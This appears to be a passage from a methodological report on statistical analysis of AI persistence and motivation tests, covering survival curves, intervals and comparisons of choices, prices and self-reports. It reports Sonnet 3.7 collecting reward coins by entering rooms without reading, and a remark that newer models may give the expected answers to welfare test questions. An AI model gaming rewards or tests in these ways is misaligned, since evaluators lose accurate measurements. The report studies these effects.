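Chance alone can produce large gaps between conditions when there are few independent observations, and a persistence test has far fewer of these than it has turns. A model that was on puzzles in turn 3 is probably still on puzzles in turn 4, so the fourth turn adds little information. Only separate runs are independent, so an analysis that counts each turn as a separate run will usually give intervals that are much too narrow.

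### How much information the turns carry

Suppose a tester has n runs of m turns each. Let r be the correlation between two turns of the same run. It is 0 if they are no more alike than turns from different runs, and 1 if all the turns in a run are the same. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation raises the variance of an average over all turns:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

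Dividing the total number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would carry the same information. For 15 runs of 50 turns with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 750 turns are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. An interval that treated all 750 turns as independent would be about five times too narrow. Longer runs hardly help, since 15 runs of 500 turns would still be equivalent to only 30 independent turns. Doubling the number of runs to 30 would raise the equivalent number to 59.

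The formula assumes that all runs are equally long and that any two turns in a run are equally alike, which is rarely exactly true. The simplest safeguard is to calculate one number per run, such as the share of turns on puzzles, and analyse those 15 numbers.

If a statistic has to be calculated from individual turns, the tester can use a cluster bootstrap. The tester draws 15 runs at random from the original 15, with repeats allowed, keeps all the turns of each drawn run, and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

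*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The data were 202 conversations between four people and several chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of messages and replies. Schessl tested 113 associations between measures of the text and labels such as whether a reply was manipulative. When Schessl treated every pair as independent, 65 associations were significant after correction for multiple tests. Only 35 of them remained significant when Schessl resampled whole conversations.

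Correcting only for the similarity of neighbouring turns would have kept all 65, so the method also has to account for differences between whole conversations. The size of the problem varies between datasets. In two public collections with at least a thousand conversations each, every association that was significant before correction remained so afterwards.

### Survival curves

Estimating the length of a stretch needs its own method because the turn limit cuts some stretches short. In an invented example, ten runs begin on puzzles. Four leave after 5, 9, 12 and 20 turns, and the other six are still on puzzles when the harness stops at turn 50. If the tester drops those six, the average is 11.5 turns, which describes only the least persistent runs. If the tester counts each of them as 50, the average is 34.6 turns, which is correct for the turns within the limit but underestimates how long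 the model would have continued without it.

A survival curve uses all ten runs without guessing how the six would have ended. It gives the estimated share of runs still on the activity after t turns. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

S(t) = Π_{j ≤ t} (1 − d_j / n_j)

where n_j is the number of runs that could still leave at turn j and d_j is the number that do. In the example the curve drops to 0.9 after turn 5, 0.8 after turn 9, 0.7 after turn 12 and 0.6 after turn 20, then stays flat. At the limit, 60% of the runs are still going. The median is the turn at which the curve reaches 50%, so here the tester can report only that it is above 50 turns. The area under the curve up to the limit is the restricted mean, which is again 34.6 turns.

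For each run, the harness has to record the turn at which observation ended and whether the model had left the activity by then. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) records the same two things for conversations in which a user tries to talk a model out of a correct answer, and it keeps only conversations in which the first answer was correct. Similarly, the curve should include only runs in which the model started the activity, and the tester should report the number of runs in which it never did.

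In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs with eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 8B. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the model could eat or wait. The models were told the reward and the number of steps, so waiting isn't free-choice persistence, but the same analysis can be applied to it.

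Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of 17 steps until the model ate the marshmallow, but in about 82% of runs it never did. The figure can't be a median over all runs, because the survival curve never came near 50%. It also doesn't fit the runs in which the model ate. If the model had waited at least 17 steps in half of those, the restricted mean would be above 17, but the reported value is 16.5. When a high share of runs is censored, readers should check how the researchers calculated the median.

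The curves also had different shapes. The hazard is the chance that a run which has lasted until turn t leaves at that turn. It was nearly constant for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, high at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and raised both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B. A single probability of continuing can describe only a constant hazard. To compare conditions without assuming one, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted the model

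log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + β · x

Here h(t) is the hazard, α_t is a separate baseline for each step, and x describes the condition. For example, telling the model that it was a child multiplied the odds of eating at any given step by 8.65 compared with telling it that it was an adult.

Using one row of data per turn in this model is not the same mistake as counting turns as runs, because each run can depart only once and the probabilities in its rows multiply to give the probability of the whole stretch. With few departures, the tester can't estimate a baseline for each of 50 turns and should group them into blocks, such as turns 1–5, 6–15 and 16–50.

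### How a turn limit shrinks differences

If q is the constant probability of continuing, a limit of 50 turns lowers the average stretch from 1 / (1 − q) to

(1 − q^50) / (1 − q)

For q = 0.95, the true average is 20 turns and the average under the limit is about 18. For q = 0.98, the figures are 50 and about 32. The second model is 2.5 times as persistent as the first, but its average under the limit is only about 1.7 times as high.

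The tester can estimate the chance of leaving per turn and extrapolate from it, but the result is uncertain. In the ten invented runs, the model left 4 times in 340 opportunities, counting 49 opportunities for each run that reached the limit. That is 1.2% per turn, which implies an average stretch of 85 turns. Because there were only four departures, the 95% interval for this average is wide, from about 33 to 310 turns.

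The extrapolation also assumes a constant hazard, but all four departures came in the first 20 turns. If the remaining runs were stuck in a loop, they might never end. A restricted mean with its limit stated ("34.6 of 50 turns") is safer as the main figure, and any extrapolation should be reported with its assumption.

### Switching, stopping and technical failure

A stretch on puzzles can end because the model switches to articles, stops the run, or something breaks. These are competing endings, since each prevents the others. Switching and stopping both count as leaving the puzzles, but a switch may mean that the alternative was attractive, while a stop may reflect a trained habit of closing a finished task.

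For each kind of ending k, the cumulative incidence is the share of runs that have ended in that way by turn t:

F_k(t) = Σ_{j ≤ t} S(j − 1) · h_k(j)

where h_k(j) is the chance that a run still on the activity ends in way k at turn j. A common mistake is to study switching by treating stops as censored. Suppose that on every turn a model has a 5% chance of switching and a 5% chance of stopping. By turn 50, about half the runs will have switched and half will have stopped. An analysis that censors the stops would estimate that 92% switch, because it describes an imaginary model that can't stop.

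Researchers need a rule for handling technical failures before the main runs begin. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) tracks badly formatted steps and excludes them by rules fixed in advance. The choice of rule hardly matters when failures are rare, but no rule can make the estimate reliable when they are as common as Gemma 3 12B's invalid actions in the empty sandbox. Kozachek and Srivastava sensibly reported every comparison with and without that model.

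Survival curves assume that a censored run would have continued like the runs still under observation. A fixed turn limit does not violate this assumption before the limit is reached, because it ends every run at the same turn. Other causes of censoring depend on the model's behaviour. A model that writes long programs reaches a time limit or fills its context in fewer turns than one that reads short articles. A program written by the model may crash the harness, and a loop detector ends the runs that would have lasted longest.

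The harness should log which limit ended each run. Kozachek and Srivastava's largest outcome category combines runs that reached the turn limit with runs that reached the time limit, so their published rates don't separate the two.

If some runs ended in a way that depends on the behaviour, the tester can calculate the result under both extreme assumptions. Suppose a server error ended the invented run that lasted 20 turns. The restricted mean is 34.6 turns if the model was about to leave, and 37.6 if it would have continued to the limit. With one failure in ten runs the range is narrow, but with four it could be wide enough to hide any difference between conditions.

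Whether a model returns after an interruption should likewise be measured separately from how quickly it returns. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of AI agents on a social network, makes the same distinction for replies. If a tester reports only the median delay among runs in which the model returned, a model that returns promptly but rarely could look persistent.

### Intervals for small samples

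If none of 15 runs returns to an activity, the true return rate could still be as high as 22%. For zero events in n runs, the upper end of an exact 95% interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is 0.22 for n = 15. The familiar formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0% plus or minus 0 instead. For 14 of 15 runs it gives an upper limit of 106%, whereas the exact interval runs from 68% to 99.8%.

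The bootstrap fails in the same way at the extremes. Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in 180 open-ended runs in the workplaces, and Kozachek and Srivastava give a bootstrap interval of 0.0 to 0.0, because resampling 180 zeros can only produce zeros. An exact interval extends to 2%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against both the familiar formula and the bootstrap when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends better frequentist intervals or Bayesian ones. For a single rate, standard software easily computes both the exact interval and the slightly narrower Wilson interval.

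An interval for net return is harder to compute because net return is a difference between two rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package for small evaluations, but the package doesn't yet cover intervals for differences between unpaired groups. An established method combines the Wilson intervals of the two groups. For the earlier example with 24 of 30 interrupted runs and 18 of 30 fresh ones, it gives −3 to 41 percentage points, almost the same as the simple formula's −3 to 43. The two methods differ more when either rate is close to 0% or 100%.

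### Wordings and scenarios as random effects

An interval calculated only from the runs covers the randomness of sampling from one model with particular wordings and files. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US standards institute NIST, separate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. Researchers testing persistence have the same choice between a claim about "these four wordings" and one about "open-ended wordings in general".

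With the four new opening prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's production rate ranged from 43% to 95% and averaged 76%, with 40 runs per wording. The standard error of that average is 3.4 points if all 160 runs count as independent, but 11.7 points if the four wordings count as a sample of possible wordings. In the second case, the 95% interval is about 37 points either way and runs past 100%, so four wordings are too few for a general claim about this model.

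A mixed model handles wordings and scenarios together. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether a run returned to its activity, it can take the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ · x + u_w + v_s + z_ws

Here p is the probability of returning, x is the condition, and u_w and v_s are random deviations for wording w and scenario s. The last term, z_ws, allows a wording's effect to vary by scenario, which is useful for Qwen2.5 7B. With the wording "It is entirely up to you what you do.", it produced something in five of its ten runs in the college workplace and in none of its runs in the other three. The same random terms can go into the hazard model for stretch length.

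The effect of the condition may vary between wordings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding a term for this (a random slope) unless the model then fails to converge. Without this term, the interval for the effect of an interruption could be too narrow, even though the model allows average return rates to differ between wordings.

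A mixed model does not make up for having few wordings. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fitted one to a small pilot, and its intervals were narrower than those from a method with fewer assumptions. The paper attributes this partly to a fast approximation that understates the extremes in small samples. A cluster bootstrap over four wordings has the same weakness, because it can draw only 35 different samples. With four or five wordings, it is more honest to report the result for each one and limit the claim to them.

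### More runs or more wordings

The tester can use a pilot to decide where further runs would help most. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for the variance of an average. With W wordings, S scenarios and R runs of each combination, a simplified version is

variance = σ_w² / W + σ_s² / S + σ_ws² / (W · S) + σ_e² / (W · S · R)

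The four σ² terms are the variances between wordings, between scenarios, between combinations of the two, and between runs of the same combination. Adding runs increases only R, so it reduces only the last term. The variance can't fall below the sum of the first three, however many runs the tester adds.

For Llama's production rates, the standard deviation between wordings is about 23 points after subtracting the part due to chance. If we hold the four workplaces fixed, the formula gives the following standard errors.

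| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wordings, 40 runs each | 160 | 11.7 points |
| 4 wordings, 80 runs each | 320 | 11.5 points |
| 8 wordings, 20 runs each | 160 | 8.5 points |
| 16 wordings, 10 runs each | 160 | 6.4 points |

Doubling the runs with the same wordings barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 160 runs over 16 wordings nearly halves it. These projections are rough, because four wordings give a very uncertain estimate of the variation between wordings. They also don't apply to every model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same calculation gives a standard deviation between wordings of only about 4 points.

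Messing found little effect of wording in other kinds of evaluation. On a safety benchmark, the wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge model contributed 43.8%. On a multiple-choice test, most of the variance came from the questions. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that varies every factor likely to matter, then sampling more of whichever contributes most to the variance. In a persistence test, the largest contributor could also be the model that labels the turns.

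Only repeating runs of the same set-up can be misleading. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around the result for one set-up while the error from choosing that set-up stayed the same. If testers also vary the prompt's wording, the new wordings must keep the same meaning, or the testers will be averaging over different experiments.

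### How many runs to plan

The 95% interval for a single rate near 50% extends roughly 1/√n either side of the estimate, where n is the number of runs. That is about 25 percentage points for 15 runs, 10 for 100 runs and 5 for 400 runs, so halving the width takes four times as many runs. Detecting a difference half as large between conditions also takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement by a coding agent takes about nine runs of a 500-task benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

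For two groups of equal size, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂ needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each group. For return rates of 80% and 70%, this is 290 runs per group. At the roughly $0.05 per run that Kozachek and Srivastava paid, all 580 runs would cost about $29, though a leading model of late 2026 could cost far more.

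When comparing stretch lengths, the number of departures matters more than the number of runs. Comparing two groups of equal size takes about 31 / (ln H)² departures in total, where H is the ratio of their hazards. The models with continuation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98 have hazards of 5% and 2%, so H is 2.5 and the tester needs about 37 departures. With a 50-turn limit, about three-quarters of the runs would depart before the limit, so 25 runs of each model would be enough. If only a tenth did, the tester would need about 370 runs in total, and raising the limit might take less compute.

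Some studies run a few tasks many times instead of covering many tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times on a single coding task. This gives a good estimate of how much identical runs vary on that task, but it can't show how the pairings would compare on another.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify the number of repetitions, either with a calculation like these or by checking that the results stabilize as runs accumulate. The second method is safe only if researchers decide when to stop based on the width of the interval. If they keep adding runs until a difference becomes significant, they will too often find a difference that isn't real.

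### Many comparisons

A persistence study that crosses several models with activities, wordings and measures can easily produce dozens of comparisons. Kozachek and Srivastava ran 55 tests to compare the empty sandbox with the workplaces. If there had been no real differences and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would have been 94%.

They used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/55, or about 0.0009, the next smallest with 0.05/54, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The drop in boundary probing passed easily, as did a rise in re-reading from 13.9 to 17.7 turns per run. The difference in production rates did not pass; its uncorrected p-value was 0.11.

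That last comparison also shows how much a result can depend on one or two models. Without Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, production was 12.1% in the workplaces and 7.7% in the sandbox, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.003. The correction requires a value near 0.001 unless many other tests have already passed, though 0.003 would look convincing as the only test in a paper. Kozachek and Srivastava rightly make no claim about production overall.

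Even the results that passed apply only to these ten models, because the tests count runs rather than models. If each model counted once and all ten moved in the same direction, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.002, which is too large for the first step of the correction. Using too few resamples can also prevent any result from passing. With Schessl's formula for bootstrap p-values, 2,000 resamples can't give a value below about 0.001, so no result could pass the first step with 55 tests. With 19,999 resamples, the lowest possible value is 0.0001.

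Kozachek and Srivastava also tested whether individual models shifted between environments more than expected by chance. The average absolute shift in production was 7.5 points. Because this average would be above zero even if nothing had changed, they got a baseline by shuffling the labels "sandbox" and "workplace" among each model's runs 10,000 times and recalculating the average each time. It was 3.6 points or less in 95% of the shuffles, so sampling noise can't explain the observed shift. A tester can use the same permutation test to check whether wording affects persistence by shuffling the wording labels within each model.

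Shuffling reproduces only the noise between runs, though, not changes in the service over time. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one workplace condition, the models' production rates changed by an average of 10.7 points, compared with the roughly 6 points expected from shuffling those runs. The sandbox runs came from an earlier study, so changes in how providers served the models could also account for part of the 7.5-point shift.

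### Fixing the analysis in advance

A correction for 55 tests works only if the researchers ran no more than 55. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out, researchers can try many prompts, settings and ways of interpreting the output far more easily with language models than with people. Someone who tries six turn limits and reports the one with the clearest result has run six analyses, even if the paper lists only one.

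Preregistration means filing a dated plan before the main runs. For a persistence test, the plan should name one main measure and fix the activity categories, turn limit, return window, exclusions, number of runs and correction for multiple tests. Testers can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results as exploratory in the write-up.

Schessl set aside 50 conversations and registered six predictions about them, but changed how the analysis treated missing values after seeing the first results. Schessl therefore describes the final version as a reanalysis. In that version, all six estimates had the predicted direction, but only two were statistically confirmed, fewer than with the old treatment. The change also affected the main result. The share of associations that failed when Schessl resampled whole conversations was 46% with the new treatment and 36% with the old one.

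### Current guidance

We found no official guidance as of late 2026 that directly covers persistence tests. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends power analysis and recording every change to the protocol. But the document leaves out evaluations of agents, evaluations of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, and a persistence test involves all three.

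Guidance for similar kinds of evaluation still helps. According to Schessl, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended standard errors that account for groups of related questions, and turns within a run are such a group. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. Under the checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values.

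### What a report must state

Readers can judge a persistence result only if the report gives the following:

- the model version, harness, dates, sampling settings and effort level, with unavailable settings marked as such
- the number of runs started, the number in which the model took up the activity, and every exclusion with its reason
- the activity categories and the rules for repeated steps, with the date on which the tester fixed them
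- the turn limit and any limit on time or tokens, and whether the model knew about them
- how many runs switched, stopped, failed or reached each limit
- the survival curve and the restricted mean, with a median only if the curve falls to 50%
- for a return test, the return rate, the rate in fresh runs, and the window for counting a return
- the result for each wording and scenario as well as the average
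- the method behind each interval, the unit it treats as independent, and whether it covers other wordings and scenarios or only repeated runs
- how the tester chose the number of runs, and whether anyone looked at the results before deciding to stop
- the number of comparisons, including those the report doesn't discuss, and the correction for them
- which analyses the tester planned in advance and which came later
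- where readers can find the transcripts, turn labels and analysis code

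## Checking persistence against choices, prices and self-reports

A tester can report everything on that list and still not know why the model persisted. Fifty turns on puzzles could reflect interest, a hint in the prompt or a transcript full of puzzles, and the tester can't tell these apart by counting turns more precisely. Psychologists compare free-choice time with reported interest because people also persist when they are ego-involved, meaning that their self-esteem depends on doing well. With a language model, a tester can make more comparisons of this kind by having it choose between tasks or charging it for an activity.

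### What agreement between measures adds

Tagliabue and Dung based their room experiment on cross-validation, which means checking a measure against others that should reflect the same thing. A sceptic can easily dismiss a single measure as invalid, but Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures agree across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all reflect the same thing.

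The argument depends on the word "independent". Suppose that two measures, x₁ and x₂, each equal the model's motivation M plus an error, e₁ or e₂, and that the errors are unrelated to M. The correlation between the measures is then

r = [Var(M) + Cov(e₁, e₂)] / √[Var(x₁) · Var(x₂)]

The first term in the numerator is real variation in motivation, and the second is anything else that pushes both measures in the same direction. For example, if a menu labels the puzzles "relaxing", a model may choose them more often and also rate them higher, so r rises even if M never varies.

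Agreement between measures is most informative when they have different weaknesses. A long transcript can inflate the number of turns a model spends on puzzles, but it can't affect a choice made in a fresh run. Choices and ratings still share a weakness, because the same model produces both by continuing a text.

### Four rooms of letters

In Tagliabue and Dung's virtual environment, a hallway connected four rooms, each holding 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on topics the model had earlier said it would like to discuss. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks such as listing facts, and criticism of the model. The harness shuffled the rooms and the letters for every session.

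Each session began with a tour, in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and wrote down its impression of each room. These impressions stayed in view for the rest of the session. The model could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway, or wait and reason. It replied to every letter it read. Its only role was "an AI agent reading letters".

Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each completed ten sessions in each of three conditions. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or 10 for Sonnet 3.7 because it tended to stall. In the free condition, entering a room cost nothing. In the cost condition, the harness notified the model after the fourth letter that it had 200 coins and that entering a room now cost 20 coins for the preferred theme, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, the model started with no coins, and after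 the fourth letter it earned 2 coins for entering the preferred room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 20 for criticism.

The table shows averages per session, calculated from the published results of each session.

| Model | Condition | Letters read | Preferred theme | Critical letters | Share on preferred theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 10.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 42.0% |
| Opus 4 | Cost | 16.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 36.4% |
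| Opus 4 | Reward | 11.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 32.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | Free | 17.4 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 54.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | Cost | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 27.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | Reward | 10.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 24.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Free | 10.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Cost | 12.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Reward | 11.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 19% |

With no coins involved, Sonnet 4 gave more than half of its reading to the preferred theme and Opus 4 gave 42%. Both models' reading matched what they said they wanted to discuss. Sonnet 3.7's share was close to the 25% that an even spread would give. In four of its ten free sessions, it read exactly two letters in every room, which looks more like exploring the whole building than following a preference.

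Sonnet 3.7's first choices suggest that it does favour its stated topics when it picks a room, although it doesn't stay with them. The coins came in only after the fourth letter, so the first choice of room is comparable across all 30 sessions of each model. Sonnet 3.7 began with the preferred theme in 16 sessions, compared with the 7 or 8 expected by chance. Opus 4 did so in 23 and Sonnet 4 in 26.

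### How much the prices and rewards show

Opus 4 still read letters on the preferred theme most when entering their room cost ten times as much as entering the room with critical letters. The theme's share fell from 42% to 36%, but the number of letters read on it rose from 4.6 to 6.0 because Opus 4 read more altogether. It read 1.6 more of these letters than critical ones per session. With only ten sessions, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.5, so it could be due to chance. For Sonnet 4, the theme's share fell by half.

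Tagliabue and Dung compare this with ordinary demand, in which a 10% rise in price typically lowers consumption by about 10%. They argue that reading of the preferred theme could have dropped almost to zero at a tenfold price difference, so a share of 25% or more still suggests a strong preference.

But the prices were a weaker constraint than they seem. The fee was for entry, so a model that had paid 20 coins could read all 20 letters in the room. The budget also hardly constrained Opus 4, which finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins in the eight sessions with a recorded balance. In one session it finished with 198 coins, so it never paid to enter the preferred room. It still read four letters there, more than in any other room, presumably before the charges began or by staying inside.

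Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also made mistakes about the costs. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money, and Sonnet 4 did not take into account that one fee let it keep reading. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for. A stricter test would charge for each letter, set a budget that covers only a few, and let the model spend leftover coins on something it is known to choose.

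The rewards had a clearer effect. Sonnet 4 read more critical letters than preferred ones in nine of its ten reward sessions and equal numbers in the tenth. Sonnet 3.7 moved even further towards the critical letters. Opus 4 read slightly more of the preferred theme (3.6 letters against 3.3), but chance could easily produce a gap that small. These averages probably understate the effect of the rewards, because the first four of the ten or twelve letters in each session came before the rewards began. Splitting each record at the fourth letter would give a fairer comparison.

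The models earned coins for entering a room, so they could collect them without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins per session, equivalent to about 57 entries to the best-paid room, but read only 5.8 letters there. A tester who counted visits would have greatly overstated the model's persistence with criticism.

Tagliabue and Dung concede that this may be a flaw in the design, but they take the differences between models as evidence of a real conflict. Sonnet 3.7 described its coin collecting as a success, while Opus 4 criticised itself for collecting coins and in one session barred itself from visiting more rooms. They argue that every model would have maximised coins if only the coins had mattered. However, the differences don't show that the letters' content held Opus 4 back, because models may also differ in how quickly they notice the trick and how much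 they tend to comment on their own conduct.

### Pauses that a letter count misses

In all three conditions, Opus 4 spent much of its time not reading. It stopped in a room or in the hallway and wrote about "a need to pause and integrate these experiences". The pauses often followed demanding letters in either the preferred room or the critical one. In the session where it barred itself from more rooms, it stayed in the hallway, began to criticize its own overthinking, entered one room without reading anything, and returned to the hallway until time ran out.

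A percentage of letters leaves all of this out. If the tester divided by all actions instead of letters, waiting might be what Opus 4 persisted with most. Tagliabue and Dung describe the pauses without giving their share of turns, but anyone can work it out from the published logs.

The set-up may have encouraged the pauses. The action was called "wait and reason", which suggests reasoning while waiting. The harness also prompted the model to write in a diary every 30 seconds, or about 40 times in a 20-minute session, and each entry gave the model more of its own reflections to continue. Sessions with no diary and a plain "wait" action would show how much of the reflection depends on these prompts. Sonnet 4 also stopped reading in some sessions, but the 100-action window may have caused this.

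### Reported motivation and task choice

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, compared self-reports with behaviour on a much wider range of tasks. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to rate how motivated they were to do each task, on a scale from 0 to 100. When a model rated the same tasks twice, its ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. Task category accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Coding ranked near the top, and chores such as counting to a billion ranked near the bottom.

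In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. The larger the gap between a model's two ratings, the more likely it was to pick the task it had rated higher. When a model made the same choice both times, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the ratings and choices agree, since the model could not see its ratings when it chose.

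The link with effort was much weaker. Reported motivation correlated with response length at 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the question, so it accounted for 3% to 9% of the variation in length. In people, interest accounts for about 16% of the variation in behaviour. The lowest correlation came from ratings given before the task and the highest from ratings given afterwards, when the model may have been describing the response it had just written. Length is also a crude measure of effort, because a good summary should be short however motivated its writer is.

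Nahum and colleagues also added sentences before some of the tasks, including a promise of a $1,000 reward and a statement that the effort was pointless. The promise raised both the ratings and the chance that a model would choose the task, although no money was paid. But across models, sentences meant to motivate did not consistently improve the work. Discouraging sentences lowered the ratings, the quality of the work and the length of the responses. A promise can thus make a model's reports and choices agree more closely without increasing its effort.

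The models had to complete every task they received or chose, so the study has no free-choice period. It shows that reported motivation can predict which activity a model will take up, but it doesn't test whether reported motivation predicts how long the model will continue when free to stop.

### Self-reports that follow the wording

Self-reports can be highly consistent and still depend on irrelevant details. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire on wellbeing, with possible total scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, and its score varied by only about 5 points across repeated runs. When the prompt also asked for the response in a code block, the average rose to 204. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 when each question followed a short fictional dialogue about self-doubt.

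Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether a tool's description alone could change a model's self-report. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data that the system always rejected, each time for a new reason. With every tool call, the model rated how aversive its situation was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One extra tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" and helping with strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

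After using this tool, all four models reported less aversiveness, by 1.17 points on average. The drop was 1.52 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low. In other runs, a neutral tool for checking the system's status lowered the ratings by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. The task remained impossible, and no run succeeded.

The description alone produced the full effect, even when the tool returned a neutral message. Szeider then instructed the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini and Grok still reported relief. Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable result.

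The ratings don't track the task under either of Szeider's two interpretations. The models may have written what suited the story, or the description may have changed their processing in a way they reported accurately, much as a sugar pill can reduce pain.

The description also seems to have affected behaviour. Grok 4 used the relief tool in 32% of its calls, compared with 10% for the neutral tool in the runs that offered it. Opus 4.5 and Gemini also used the relief tool more. The choice and the self-report agree here, but a few words in the menu probably caused both.

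A persistence study can include a similar check by offering the same puzzles under a plain name in some runs and as "refreshing puzzles" in others. If the model both rates the puzzles higher and works on them longer under the second name, the agreement between the two measures is weak evidence about the puzzles themselves.

### Task preferences in system cards

Developers now publish their own preference tests. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had models choose between paired tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks, as summarised in *Task Preferences*. For every model, the best predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first to show a significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work that leaves room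 for independent exploration.

These results suggest which activities to offer such a model. If it favours hard, open-ended tasks, it may stay with a simulator longer than with a list of easy puzzles. But Anthropic also trains for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the choices may partly reflect what the model has learned about how a good assistant behaves. The ranking could change in a free-choice period, when nobody needs help.

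Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, adds a test of trade-offs. Compared with most earlier models, Mythos 5.1 less often gave up helpfulness for changes meant to improve its own welfare. Its ratings of its own circumstances were mildly positive and highly consistent across repeated interviews. The concern it expressed most often was that its self-reports might not be valid, because training might have taught it to answer positively. That concern may itself be a product of training, but it is a real difficulty in interpreting self-reports.

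The problem may grow as models improve. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, warns that Opus 5 seems better than earlier models at giving the right answers to test questions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment in the newer Mythos 5.2's card.

### Four explanations and a withdrawn reward

Tagliabue and Dung consider whether their models were merely completing patterns or playing roles. Both views seem to predict less coherent behaviour than Opus 4 showed, but they admit that either is flexible enough to fit the results. Sharper predictions are possible for four explanations of why a model keeps solving puzzles:

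- **Training prior.** Training has made puzzles a likely choice from almost any open-ended start.
- **Implied instruction.** The model treats something in the text, such as an unfinished puzzle, as a request.
- **Continuing its own text.** Earlier turns on puzzles make further ones more likely.
- **Intrinsic motivation.** The model pursues puzzles for their own sake.

Offering a reward does little to distinguish these tendencies. A model with any of them might choose the option that pays most, because it has learned from a lot of text that people pay for what they want done. Sonnet 4 may have moved to the critical letters because the coins outweighed its preference, or because it took the highest payment as a hint about where to go.

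The explanations diverge more when the reward ends. The table gives their predictions for a model that normally favours puzzles over articles.

| Explanation | After a reward for puzzles ends | After a reward for articles ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training prior | Puzzles return to their usual share | Puzzles return to their usual share |
| Implied instruction | Depends on what the final message suggests | Depends on what the final message suggests |
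| Continuing its own text | Puzzles stay above their usual share | Puzzles stay below their usual share |
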